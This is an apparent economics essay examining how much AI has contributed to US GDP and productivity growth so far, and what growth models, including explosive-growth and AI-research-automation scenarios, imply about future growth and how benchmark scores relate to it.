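Part of recent growth comes from building data centres, which raises GDP even if nobody ever uses them. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) gives early estimates that business investment in computers grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter of 2026, and investment in software at 9.6%. But much of the equipment is imported. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $60 million on imported servers, statisticians add $100 million of investment and subtract $60 million of imports, so GDP rises by $40 million.

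*The AI Buildout and the Economy*, by the Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), estimates how much AI-related investment contributes to growth each quarter after subtracting imports. This net contribution varies widely, as Axios reports in *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). In the last quarter of 2025, AI-related investment added about 0.75 percentage points to annualised growth, but imports subtracted 0.61, leaving 0.14. In the next quarter, the net contribution was 0.73 points, about a third of the economy's 2.1% growth.

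The investment bank ING also puts the share at about a third for 2026, but the figure depends on what counts as AI. Knightley (2026), in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, attributes 50% of growth in the year to mid-2026 to technology investment when he includes all information-processing equipment and ignores imports. Counting only computers and software lowers this to 44%, and subtracting imports lowers it to 36%, which still includes ordinary office computers.

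Rising share prices have also encouraged richer households to spend more. Knightley estimates that this adds $144 billion a year to consumer spending, or 0.44% of GDP. His figure is probably too high because he credits AI with the whole rise in household financial wealth since ChatGPT came out.

Investment creates a misleading link between scores and growth. Investors may respond to better scores by paying for more data centres, which raises GDP at once. The scores would then predict growth even if the models never saved anyone any work. If investors lost confidence, this part of growth would shrink no matter how good the models were.

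The national accounts don't record the gains from using AI separately. If an accounting firm uses AI to serve more clients, statisticians record more accounting services. Econbrowser's *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth* calls the Fed economists' estimate a "mechanical decomposition" because it leaves out efficiency gains in other sectors. AI's total contribution to growth could therefore be larger than a third. But investment in AI may have displaced other investment, such as housing, which would make the contribution smaller.

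### Why the national figures cannot settle the matter

Any two series that rise steadily will be correlated, whatever the cause. Suppose a benchmark score is 10%, 35%, 70% and 95% in four successive years, while output per hour grows by 2% a year, as it did before anyone used AI. The correlation between them is 0.998, although AI has had no effect on output.

A better test is whether productivity grows faster when scores rise faster, but four years is too short for this. Suppose productivity growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points, and each year is independent of the others. The number of years needed before an effect reaches two standard errors is then:

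years = (2 × 1.2 / effect)²

An effect of three points a year would show up in the figures within a year, so they are good evidence against an immediate boom. But it would take about 12 years to detect an effect of 0.68 points a year, which is Aghion and Bunel's estimate, and more than a thousand to detect Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 points, so the figures don't let us distinguish between most economists' estimates.

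Statisticians also revise their figures. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reports that the government first put that quarter's growth at 3.4%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gave the original figure for annual growth in output per hour, which was later revised to 2.4%. That small revision is more than four times Acemoglu's estimate of AI's yearly effect. Quarterly figures are even less stable. GDP growth fell to 0.2% in late 2025, and Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) attributes much of the later improvement to firms building up unsold stock.

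The apparent effect of AI also depends on the baseline. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year in the current business cycle, which began in late 2019, three years before ChatGPT's release. That is 0.8 percentage points faster than in the previous cycle, from 2007 to 2019, but only 0.1 points faster than the average since 1947.

In *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) compare recent productivity growth with a 2015–19 baseline. Output per hour grew by 1.43% a year in the baseline period and by 2.16% a year between late 2022 and mid-2025, which left it almost 2% above the earlier trend. Their model, which uses workers' reports of the time AI saves them, implies that AI could have added up to 1.3%. The two figures fit together well, but there would be no excess growth to explain if the baseline were the average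 since 1947. Bick and colleagues also warn against reading the match as proof that AI caused the growth.

### What workers and firms report

Surveys give more direct evidence because respondents report whether they use AI and how much time it saves them. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* presents results from a quarterly US survey that Bick, Blandin and Deming designed.

| | Third quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
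|---|---|---|
| Workers who used AI for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Working hours in which people used AI | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Working hours saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| Hours saved per hour of AI use | 0.39 | 0.35 |

The last row shows the hours saved per hour of use, which fell slightly even though models got much better. Workers saved more time because they used AI more, and there is no sign that an hour with a better model saved more time than an hour with an older one. New users may have jobs where AI helps less, which would hide some improvement.

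How much higher scores raise productivity also depends on what people use AI for. Economists surveyed workers in the United States and six European countries in 2025 and 2026 and found that 55% of AI users wrote messages with it, 51% looked up facts, and 46% interpreted, translated or summarised text. Models could already do much of this well in 2024, and getting better at research-level mathematics doesn't make them much better at tasks like writing emails.

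If workers had turned all the time AI saved them into extra output, the increase in those savings since 2024 would have raised productivity growth by about a third of a percentage point a year. But the time savings are workers' own guesses, and the developers in METR's first trial thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. The survey of the United States and Europe also counted any saving above four hours a week as five hours, so someone whose AI agents saved 20 hours would be recorded as saving five.

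Even the share of Americans who use generative AI is uncertain. Bick and colleagues found that 54.6% of US adults under 65 used it in 2025, while Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts US adoption at 28.3%.

Firms mostly expect their gains to come later. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fed study*, describes research at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that used an AI model to search about 490,000 transcripts of calls between companies and investors. About 95% of the sentences linking AI to productivity concerned future gains, and this share has barely changed since 2023. Executives have reasons to sound optimistic to investors, so the lack of realised gains is more informative than the promises. But in a smaller survey of businesses in and around Missouri, described in the bank's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment*, firms said AI was helping them produce more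 with their existing staff.

### Comparing industries

Comparing industries avoids some of the problems of national figures because a recession or a change in interest rates affects every industry at once, though not equally. AI use also differs widely between industries. According to the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*, people in information services used AI for 14% of their working hours and saved 2.6% of their time. In leisure, accommodation and other services, they used it for 2.3% of their hours and saved 0.6%.

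Soto and colleagues compared US sectors with high, medium and low exposure to AI. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed sectors, such as information and finance, but the trends in all three groups have been fairly consistent over time. The difference in growth is therefore not evidence of an AI effect by itself, though it would be if it were widening.

The survey economists found a more positive result across industries in 29 European countries. Productivity grew faster in industries where more firms used AI in 2025, after allowing for differences between countries and between types of industry. For every ten percentage points of extra AI adoption, output per worker grew 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points a year faster in 2022–24. They found no such relationship in 2015–19, before generative AI, which suggests that the adopting industries had not always grown faster.

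The pattern was similar in the United States. Industries where AI adoption among workers was 10 percentage points higher had about 2.9 percentage points more cumulative productivity growth between late 2022 and late 2025, relative to their earlier trends.

But the reported time savings can explain only about a fifth of the 2.9 points. US workers who used AI said it saved them 6.1% of their hours on average, so if ten more workers in every hundred use it, the industry saves about 0.6% of its hours. AI may also raise output in ways that workers don't notice, such as through better decisions or automated systems. It is at least as likely that industries doing well for other reasons adopted more AI, or that something else, such as a change in demand after the pandemic, helped the same industries. The economists do not claim that AI caused the difference.

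Other comparisons also find uneven gains. The trade publication TechInformed describes an Atlanta Fed working paper that found productivity gains from AI and forecast stronger gains in 2026, especially in finance and highly skilled services. A Kansas City Fed analysis, cited by Lichtenberg, found that a few industries accounted for most of the recent improvement in productivity. These comparisons are all between industries that use more or less AI, so they can show whether AI helps but not how much an extra ten points on a benchmark would add to productivity.

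### AI companies' revenue

AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than GDP. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). That growth is good evidence that customers want its products. But the company had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so its customers were not paying enough to cover its costs.

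Forecasters who compare revenue with benchmark scores have to check how each company counts revenue. In September, news outlets reported that OpenAI had annualised revenue of $70 billion. Axios explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026) that this figure included the full value of sales through partners, which is how Anthropic counts its own. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model and the developer receives $20, the developer's revenue is $100 by one method and $20 by the other. The gap between $70 billion and OpenAI's lower figure of $50 billion therefore came from accounting, and comparing the lower figure directly with Anthropic's would be misleading.

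OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). Benchmark scores continued to rise during those months. Two months is too short a time to prove much, and customers may have switched to competitors, but the pause shows that a company's revenue doesn't necessarily rise as its models improve.

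Revenue is also small compared with the economy. TechInformed reports that five large technology companies invested $412 billion in 2025, equal to 1.31% of US GDP. That implies a GDP of about $31 trillion, so $50 billion in OpenAI revenue would be only 0.16% of GDP, even if all of its customers were American. Customers could benefit by much more than they pay, which is one reason revenue can't replace productivity data.

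### Solow's paradox and the electric factory

In 1987, the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Productivity growth sped up in the late 1990s, and economists have since used "Solow's paradox" to describe a long delay between a technology's arrival and its measurable effects.

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David explained the delay by comparing computers to electric power. In steam-powered factories, one large engine drove the machines through shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand near the shafts. Many owners at first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept everything else, which saved some fuel but changed little about the work. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange machines in the order of the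 work, build lighter single-storey factories and stop one machine without stopping the rest. It took until the 1920s, some forty years after the first power stations opened, for electric motors to supply about half of the power in US factories.

If AI follows this pattern, using a chatbot to write the same emails is like replacing the steam engine, and the large gains require firms to reorganise their work. The surveys fit this explanation well, since many people use AI but only for a small part of their working hours. Aakash Kalyani, an economist who worked on the St. Louis Fed study, told Lichtenberg that technologies usually take 20 to 30 years to spread, and that three to five years would be a huge change from the past.

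The comparison doesn't show that a boom will come. Economists study electricity and computers because those technologies turned out to be important, and a disappointing technology would also have had little effect in its first four years. AI could spread faster than electricity did, since firms already own the computers it needs. Stanford HAI estimates that generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. But that estimate counts people who have used AI at least once, which is much easier than redesigning a company around it.

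### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation takes time and also distorts the statistics, as Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson describe in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A firm that adopts a new technology invests in training its staff, reorganising its data and designing new procedures. Statisticians mostly don't count these investments as output because the firm doesn't sell them, but they do count the hours spent on them, so productivity appears to fall. Later, the new procedures help the firm produce more goods to sell, and measured productivity rises faster than true productivity, so the error looks like a J when plotted over time.

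For total factor productivity, the relationship is roughly:

measured growth ≈ true growth − (i × growth in hidden investment) + (k × growth in hidden capital)

Hidden investment is the uncounted work of reorganisation. Hidden capital is what that work builds up, such as better procedures. If hidden investment is 2% of output and grows by 30% a year, it lowers measured growth by 0.6 percentage points. If hidden capital produces 1% of output and grows by 20% a year, it raises measured growth by 0.2 points, so measured growth is 0.4 points too low. Years later, hidden investment might be 4% of output and grow by only 5% a year, while hidden capital produces 6% of output and grows by 10%. Measured growth would then be 0.4 points too high.

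The J-curve probably accounts for some of the lag, but to hide a full percentage point of productivity growth, firms would have to increase their unmeasured investment by at least 1% of GDP, or more than $300 billion, every year. That is about three quarters of what the five technology companies invested in 2025. The surveys, in which people used AI for 6.3% of their working hours, show little sign of reorganisation on that scale outside the AI industry. The St. Louis Fed study found that firms that speak positively about AI have increased their investment and research, but most of that spending is already in the statistics.

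### Benefits that GDP does not count

GDP may also miss benefits that people already enjoy. Consumer surplus is the difference between what something is worth to people and what they pay for it. Someone who would pay $30 a month for a chatbot but uses it for free gains $30 a month in consumer surplus, and GDP doesn't change. Economists often estimate consumer surplus by asking how much people would accept to give up a product for a month. Stanford HAI puts the US consumer surplus from generative AI at $172 billion a year in early 2026, up from $112 billion in early 2025.

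That is more than three times OpenAI's annualised revenue, but it is too small to explain why productivity has not boomed. The $60 billion increase is about 0.2% of GDP, so counting all of it would have raised growth that year by about 0.2 percentage points. Even that overstates the mismeasurement, because GDP also leaves out the consumer surplus from other products, including those people may have stopped using when they switched to AI. When people use a free chatbot at work, part of the benefit already enters GDP through their employer's output.

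Serdar Ozkan, another economist on the St. Louis Fed study, suggests that productivity figures may also miss gains because AI lowers the prices of what it helps produce. Suppose a design studio used to sell 100 logos at $50 each and now sells 200 at $25. Its revenue is still $5,000. Statisticians who adjust that revenue for the price of logos will find that output has doubled, but if they use a general price index, they will find no increase. Soto and colleagues note that price declines can distort the figures for services, where statisticians often infer output from revenue. Nobody has yet shown that this error is large for AI.

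### How each explanation could turn out to be wrong

There may also be little lag to explain. If the share of work hours that AI saves rises by a third of a percentage point each year, and workers use half of that time to produce more, AI adds less than 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which is too little to detect in national figures. This explanation doesn't require hidden output or a future boom, and it fits the evidence up to mid-2026 at least as well as the others.

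The explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different expectations for the years to 2030. The thresholds in the table are rough.

| Explanation | What to expect by about 2030 | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow reorganisation | AI use deepens gradually, firms that redesign their work pull ahead, and national productivity growth stays near 2% | Several years of growth above 3%, or widespread redesign that brings no gain |
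| J-curve | Firms that spend most on reorganising look less productive at first and then overtake the rest | Spending on reorganisation levels off, but measured productivity does not speed up within a few years |
| Uncounted benefits | Consumer surplus grows by hundreds of billions of dollars a year while measured productivity barely changes | Consumer surplus keeps growing by only about $60 billion a year, or better price data reveal no missing output |
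| Small effect so far | Hours saved rise slowly, and sectors with high exposure to AI keep roughly their old lead in productivity growth | Hours saved per hour of AI use rise sharply, or the lead of exposed sectors widens |

The J-curve is the hardest to disprove because it fits both weak and strong productivity growth, depending on the stage firms have reached. Researchers can test it only by measuring spending on training and reorganisation separately and checking whether the firms that spent most improve later.

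AI's effect on productivity could show up in the gap between more and less exposed sectors sooner than in the national average. If the most exposed sectors make up a quarter of the economy and AI raises their productivity growth by two percentage points, the gap would widen by two points, but national growth would rise by only half a point, which is easy to miss. Soto and colleagues list a widening gap among the signs of a shift to broader economic change, though they caution that exposed sectors may follow different trends for reasons unrelated to AI.

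## Could AI move the economy to a much higher rate of growth, and which tests would warn of it?

The evidence so far fits a modest one-time gain in output. For growth to stay much higher, AI would have to remove the current limit on growth, which in standard growth theory is labour. An economy can add machines through investment, but it can't add workers or researchers that way. Trammell and Korinek review two ways AI could change this. Machines could replace labour throughout production, or AI could replace the people who develop new technology.

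### When machines can do every job

A firm that doubles its machines without hiring anyone usually gets much less than double the output, because the new machines need people to run them. If machines could do every job, output would grow in proportion to capital. The growth rate would be:

growth = sA − δ

Here s is the share of output that people invest, A is the yearly output from each unit of capital, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. With s at 0.25 and δ at 0.05, the economy grows by about 3% a year if A is 0.33 and by 45% if A is 2. A machine produces output worth its own price in three years in the first case and in six months in the second.

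Machines do all the work in both cases, and only their cost differs. If the computers and robots that replace one worker produce $60,000 of output a year, A is 0.33 when they cost $180,000 and 2 when they cost $30,000. The AI would get the same benchmark score in both cases unless the benchmark accounted for cost.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, estimate how cheap a "digital worker" would have to be for the world economy to grow by 30% a year, even if technology stopped improving. The most it could cost is $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that people invest, or about $15,000 if they invest 20%. They use an estimate that the human brain performs 10¹⁵ calculations a second. Hardware with that much computing power also cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices, so growth of 30% a year was just within reach on these assumptions.

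If the brain instead performs ten times as many calculations, a digital worker would cost $150,000, and explosive growth would look unlikely at that price. But hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate they would fall to a tenth in just over eight years. Chips also lose value quickly. In the earlier example, raising the depreciation rate δ from 0.05 to 0.3 cuts growth from 45% to 20%.

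The more serious omission from Erdil and Besiroglu's $15,000 is the cost of robots. They estimate that an industrial welding robot costs around $100,000. Anthropic's study of robots found that robots rarely cost less than people and are getting cheaper only slowly. Cheap computing could therefore make office work abundant long before machines could cheaply replace labour throughout production.

Natural resources would also slow growth, because people can't manufacture more land. In Trammell and Korinek's model, growth settles at the rate of technological progress divided by the share of income that goes to land and other fixed resources. If technology improves by 1% a year and that share is 5%, the economy grows by 20% a year. Today labour is also hard to expand, so about two-thirds of income goes to inputs in limited supply, and the same formula gives growth of 1.5% a year.

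### When AI replaces researchers

Economists often describe the growth of technology with an equation like this:

g = c × R^λ × T^(−β)

T is the level of technology, g is its growth rate, R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. For g to stay constant, research effort has to keep growing, and technology then grows λ/β times as fast as research effort.

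Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that λ/β is about one-third for the US economy. Research effort therefore has to grow by about 3% a year for technology to improve by 1% a year. The world can't sustain that growth forever with human researchers, because population growth is slowing.

If AI did the research, better technology would raise output, and higher output would pay for more computers to do research. Doubling technology (T) would double research (R), which would multiply the growth rate by 2^λ. Ideas would also become harder to find, which would divide the growth rate by 2^β. Growth would therefore accelerate only if λ were greater than β. If λ were 0.5 and β were 1.5, a ratio that fits the estimate of one-third, each doubling of technology would halve its growth rate.

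On that estimate, automating research while people still did the rest of the work would not cause explosive growth. If the population grew by 1% a year, technology would improve by 0.5% a year in the long run instead of 0.33%. Growth could still surge temporarily. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could have run about ten million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers.

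Research on AI may be more productive than research in general. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use r for the ratio λ/β and cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 in three subfields of AI. If r stayed at these levels after AI took over all AI research, and nothing else slowed progress, AI's abilities would be improving ten times faster within about a year and a half, but this would not yet be an explosion in economic growth.

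The two routes are much more powerful together. Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth accelerates if the returns to inputs that people can produce more of, plus λ/β, exceed 1. Capital earns about a third of income today, so the sum is about 0.33 + 0.32 = 0.65. If machines replaced all labour and only a 5% share for land remained, the sum would be 0.95 + 0.32 = 1.27, and growth would accelerate even if ideas kept getting harder to find at the historical rate.

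### The case for explosive growth

In a 2021 report, Tom Davidson argues from history as well as theory. For most of history, higher output allowed the population to grow, and more people had more ideas, which raised output further. This feedback loop ended around 1900, when families in richer countries began having fewer children. AI workers could restore it, because an economy can use its output to make more of them. Erdil and Besiroglu report that Davidson gave explosive growth a 30% chance this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

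Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds that growth would become explosive once AI can replace people at nearly all work, and they consider any estimate below 20% unreasonably low. They also give about even odds that AI will reach that point and explosive growth will follow by 2100, although this should be less likely. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues forecast growth of only 3.5% a year even if AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks.

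Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate depends partly on how they weigh nine objections. They judge it "unlikely" that regulation, scarce resources, slow automation, unreliable AI or flawed statistics would prevent explosive growth, and "very unlikely" that any of the other four would, including people's preference for human service. Several unlikely obstacles can add up. If five independent objections each had a 20% chance of being decisive, there would be a 67% chance that at least one was. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the real probability is lower because the objections are related. For example, if intelligence turns out to be very useful for getting around one bottleneck, it will probably help with others.

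Even a one-time gain could bring explosive growth for a while. The hundredfold gain from making 90% of tasks free, with σ (the elasticity of substitution) at 0.5 and workers able to move, would mean growth of 58% a year if spread over ten years, but 12% if spread over forty, which is below the usual threshold for explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu think forty years is about the slowest plausible transition, but they consider the argument from a one-time gain their weakest, partly because the world might not have enough chips to do so much work.

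Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates these feedback loops in a model that anyone can run. The first of its three parts converts investment into "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better hardware and software. The second uses effective compute to determine which tasks AI can do and how many digital workers are available for them. The third calculates output, some of which is reinvested in AI. Users can change how much bottlenecks limit production and whether displaced workers find other jobs.

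GATE is more useful for comparing assumptions than for predicting a date. It leaves out shortages of training data, treats the set of tasks as fixed and doesn't distinguish physical from mental work in what AI can automate. It also assumes that a single planner chooses how much the whole economy invests, and real governments and companies might invest differently. The basic calculation doesn't use benchmark scores, because the model assumes that computing power determines what AI can do.

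Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that explosive growth doesn't require full automation. In their simulation, AI takes over all software research but only 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and within six years the model reaches a singularity, the point at which output becomes infinite. Progress in software makes chips more productive, better chips help research, and higher output pays for more of both. Real output can't become infinite, so the result is best read as a sign that these feedback loops can overcome diminishing returns until something outside the model stops them.

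The loops also differ in how likely they are to sustain accelerating AI progress on their own. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the chance at roughly 50% for software improvements, about 65% for better chip designs and about 80% for producing more chips. But the loops most likely to work are also the slowest, since companies can install better software at once but need years to build factories.

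### Weak links

Aghion, Jones and Jones showed in 2019 that automation can continue indefinitely without growth accelerating. In their model, as Trammell and Korinek explain, growth stays constant if capital is plentiful and machines take over the same fraction of the remaining tasks every year. With σ at 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year produces growth of 2% a year. At that pace, the automated share would rise from 50% to 75% in about seventy years, and to 87.5% in the next seventy.

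Jones and Tonetti build on this model and let automation speed up as new ideas make machines better. If AI continues the historical pattern of US business, growth rises only to about 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than on the old trend. For the first 75 years, the results are almost the same whether machines eventually do everything or people always have to do 3% of tasks. After that, growth explodes in the first case and falls to about 0.5% a year in the second.

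Growth is much faster if machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. It then exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones and Tonetti's work therefore doesn't rule out explosive growth. It shows that weak links delay an explosion by decades if machines improve at the historical rate, but AI might change that rate.

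Davidson and colleagues likewise find that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough. The two groups disagree mainly about how quickly AI will take over the hardest tasks, and neither can settle that question from theory.

### Energy, experiments and regulation

Physical limits leave room for a burst of growth. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that sunlight delivers about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and that built-up areas cover about 1.5% of habitable land. They conclude that output could grow roughly a hundredfold without using energy or land more efficiently. At 30% a year, that would take about eighteen years. The more immediate problem is building power stations and factories fast enough. China's economy has grown by about 15% in its best years, and explosive growth would require twice that rate across the world.

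AI research has its own bottlenecks. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited evidence suggests that software progress can't cause an explosion by itself if experiments need proportionally more computing power as models grow. It is unclear whether they do, since developers can already learn something about large models by experimenting on small ones. Training a leading model can also take three months or more, regardless of how many AI researchers there are.

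Adding researchers also helps only if they can divide the work. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* criticises standard growth models for assuming that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. A thousand researchers can test a thousand ideas at once, but if each experiment depends on the result of the last, most of the researchers have to wait. The article still predicts that automated research will produce a technological explosion, though perhaps a later one.

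Regulation could matter more than any technical limit, but it would have to be strict and last a long time. Erdil and Besiroglu compare AI with the machinery of the industrial revolution. Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted exports of machines, but people smuggled both out, and the government had given up by the 1840s. Local opposition to AI has been more effective. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a report that developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 after local resistance.

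### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus proposed using ordinary economic statistics to detect an approaching acceleration in growth. He reasoned that if machines were becoming good substitutes for labour, capital's share of income should rise, capital should grow faster than output, information technology should make up a growing share of capital, and productivity growth should speed up. He concluded that a singularity was not near.

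Recent data are mixed. Capital's share of income in US private business rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, according to Jones and Tonetti. Nordhaus's theory predicts a rise, but at that pace the share would take about 150 years to reach 100%. Trammell and Korinek put spending on information-processing equipment at less than 2% of US GDP in 2024, though it has grown quickly since. Productivity growth remains close to its long-run average.

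These tests cover the whole economy, including work that no benchmark measures. But they could miss an acceleration driven by research. In one version of Jones and Tonetti's computer-industry scenario, capital's share stays near 37% even as growth approaches 10% a year. The tests also show a change only after firms have put AI to use, so they would give little warning of a sudden change in what AI can do.

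### Measuring AI's contribution to research

An earlier warning would have to come from the conditions in the growth models. Benchmarks cover only some of them.

| Condition for faster growth | What researchers would have to measure | Does a benchmark score show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every essential task | Tasks that still need people | Only for tasks in the benchmark |
| Machines are cheap enough | Cost of the computers and robots that replace a worker | Rarely |
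| Better models speed up research | Research progress with older and newer models | Indirectly |
| Research effort outpaces the growing difficulty of ideas | Growth in efficiency relative to growth in research effort | No |
| Companies can run enough AI researchers | Computing power available for research, and the work done with it | No |

Tests of research ability bear most directly on the third condition. Cunningham and colleagues report that leading models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but often fail at complex debugging. In an Anthropic comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. Results from METR's test of AI-designed evaluations were less encouraging about the models' judgement.

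Even a perfect score on such tests would not show how much research AI could do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, from efficiency, how much work it does with a given amount of computing power. Greater capability increases what people and AI could achieve with unlimited computing power, but it doesn't increase the amount of automated labour available.

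Suppose a company has 5,000 researchers and enough chips for AI to do the work of another 5,000. If AI can do 90% of research tasks and σ is 0.5, unlimited computing power would raise research capacity a hundredfold, but with the chips the company has, capacity can at most double.

Anthropic publishes a more direct measure of its own research. In a September 2026 post, it estimated from ratings by its own models that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August. Chan and colleagues give 1% for March. This is strong evidence that companies are handing over more of their research to AI, but it doesn't show how fast that research is going. The share would rise if Claude took on many small projects that people wouldn't have bothered with, even if the important ones went no faster.

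Under the bottleneck formula with σ at 0.5, research capacity would rise by at most 83% if AI made 26% of research tasks free and people moved to the remaining tasks. Claude also helps with work that people lead, so the total effect could be larger.

Cunningham, an economist at METR, and his colleagues try to calculate how much AI would have to speed up research for AI progress to accelerate without any growth in human labour or computing power. By their estimate, doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points. Progress would sustain itself if those points made research about twice as productive, which requires each point to raise research productivity by roughly 15%.

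The actual gain per point appears to be below the threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff have since reported being about four times as productive with AI, a gain of 9% per point. They would have had to become nearly twelve times as productive to reach the threshold. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive, a gain of only 2–4% per point.

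Both figures rely on people's own estimates, and the four-fold gain is probably too high. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that r is 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. With Chan and colleagues' range of 1.2 to 1.9, the threshold would be between about 13% and 8%, and at the lower end a gain of 9% would already be enough. This comparison is rough, because the two groups define research effort slightly differently, but it shows that the answer depends on r, which no benchmark measures.

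The gain per point is probably also rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate the value of the newest models. Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI. They also suggest randomised trials to measure how much extra capability speeds up research. Without such data, outsiders can see that models are getting better at research tasks but can't tell whether the loop has become self-sustaining.

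Faster AI research might also do little for the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that AI will first accelerate in a narrow set of easily checked abilities, such as optimising code. Jones and Tonetti calculate that even unlimited free software would directly add only about 2% to GDP if σ is 0.5. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) proposes linking benchmarks to progress in particular fields, because AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it does, how productive it is at them and how severe the bottlenecks are. A test of cancer research would have to account for clinical trials as well as the quality of a model's hypotheses.

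Progress could also speed up for a while and then stall. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost $1 million each, and AI finds a way to make one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total falls from $2 million to $1.01 million, and further improvements to that process could save at most another $10,000. A benchmark based on that process would show a hundredfold gain, even though the total cost of training fell by slightly less than half.

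### Why a score may not show the threshold

If progress became self-sustaining, its speed would hardly change at first. Suppose AI does all AI research on a fixed number of chips, β is 0.5, and the efficiency of algorithms doubles in six months. The next doubling takes 5.6 months if r is 1.2 and 6.4 months if r is 0.8. Researchers could easily mistake a difference that small for noise in their tests. After ten doublings, the next one takes three months if r is 1.2 and a year if r is 0.8.

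A benchmark score can also stay the same while economic growth rises sharply. Machines that could already do every job perfectly would score 100% on any benchmark, but they might cost so much that A is only 0.33. If their price then halved every two and a half years, A would reach 2.64 after seven and a half years. With s at 0.25 and δ at 0.05, growth would rise from about 3% a year to 61%. This assumes that robots get cheaper as fast as chips have, which hasn't happened so far.

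Because the last bottlenecks matter most, benchmark scores could climb at a steady rate for a long time while economic growth stayed modest. Growth could then rise sharply once machines took over the final essential tasks. Charles Jones expects growth to accelerate substantially only after AI has removed the vast majority of bottlenecks.

Trammell and Korinek describe a threshold that the economy can cross without any improvement in AI. Suppose a robot can do everything a worker does but costs $60,000 a year, while the worker earns $50,000. Nobody buys the robot at first, but if wages rise by 2% a year, it becomes the cheaper option after a little over nine years. From then on, investment can expand the workforce. The robot's abilities and its scores on any test of them stay the same throughout.

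## Do forecasters disagree about what AI will be able to do, or about what that will change?

Forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade run from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Future benchmark scores could show who was right if forecasters disagree about what AI will be able to do. But if they disagree about the effects of those abilities, two people could predict every score correctly and still make very different growth forecasts.

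### Three scenarios for 2030

Karger and colleagues asked separately about AI's abilities and its effects. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy institutes, 401 members of the public, and 38 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The survey took eight hours on average. Few of the nearly 5,000 experts invited took part, so those who did may not be typical, although the researchers weighted the economists' answers to correct for differences in experience and location.

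The forecasters considered three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days. Robots wash dishes as fast as people, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
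- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It can compress years of research into months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

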